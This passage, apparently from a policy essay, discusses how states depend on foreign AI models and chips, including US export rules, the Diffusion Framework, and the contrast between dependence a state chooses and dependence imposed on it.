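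The ministry is in a much worse position. Suppose it has spent two years adapting a closed American model to its tax records. Its contract probably won't protect it if American law requires the provider to withdraw the model. Moving to another model could take months, during which the tax office would fall behind. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that two days after the June order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it was "never a good idea to have one option". The ministry could give itself a second option by keeping its data in a portable form and regularly testing another model under a different government's control.

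Suppose a state may host advanced chips only if American companies operate them. The state can tax and inspect the site, and its courts can give orders to the operator's local company, so it has more power than an ordinary cloud customer. But the US government could order the operator to stop, and the state could not lawfully buy its own chips to replace the service.

No country is in exactly this position. Malaysia and the four other countries named in the rule of November 2026 come closest, because the rule favours American operators, but local companies can still apply for a chip licence. If officials approve most applications quickly, leaving a foreign operator will be expensive but possible. If they refuse most of them, these countries will be close to the situation in the third row of the table. Their governments can comment on the rule, but the US government decides whether to act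 on those comments.

### Dependence a state chose and dependence imposed on it

Norway could have bought as many chips as it liked, but it mostly used foreign services instead. If that turns out badly, Norwegians can blame their own government and elect another one. Pettit makes a similar distinction between limits that a state accepts in a treaty and limits that outsiders impose on it.

The Diffusion Framework would have forced dependence on foreign providers for frontier training. According to a critical analysis in The Diplomat, even the extra allowances for approved companies would have kept their clusters about a year behind what frontier training would need. It concludes that the rule would have created a "two-tiered world order".

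The same article argues that the cap would not have held countries back, because the Chinese developer DeepSeek had just trained a strong model on little more than 2,000 chips. This is hard to reconcile with its claim that the cap would divide the world in two. A more careful claim would be that the cap allowed countries to train good models at the time but could have become more restrictive as frontier clusters and ordinary demand grew.

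A government that refuses a chip licence interferes more clearly than a provider that ends a service, because it stops a sale that both the seller and the buyer want, whereas the provider is withdrawing its own product. The objection that nobody has a right to another company's product therefore does not apply to the blocked sale.

An imposed chip limit also makes a country's other dependence worse, because the state can no longer bargain with cloud providers by threatening to build its own data centre. In Singh and Sengupta's model, control over AI models depends partly on the product of data and compute. If a chip limit halves a country's compute, each further investment in local data adds half as much control through that product.

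Many cases lie between choice and imposition. The United Arab Emirates voluntarily accepted American limits on its cooperation with China, but it risked going without the chips it wanted if it refused. Early choices can also become hard to reverse. After a country has relied on foreign clouds for ten years, its engineers may have moved abroad and its ministries may no longer know how to run their own systems.

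A limit is less arbitrary if the state can end it by meeting published conditions. The Diffusion Framework partly met this standard because a government could earn a higher cap, but American officials would still have decided whether it qualified. If an embargo states no conditions for lifting it, the state can only wait or look for another supplier.

Clear conditions can also benefit the supplier. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* predicts that the United States will keep its influence only while its models are clearly better and allies find the terms of dependence credible.
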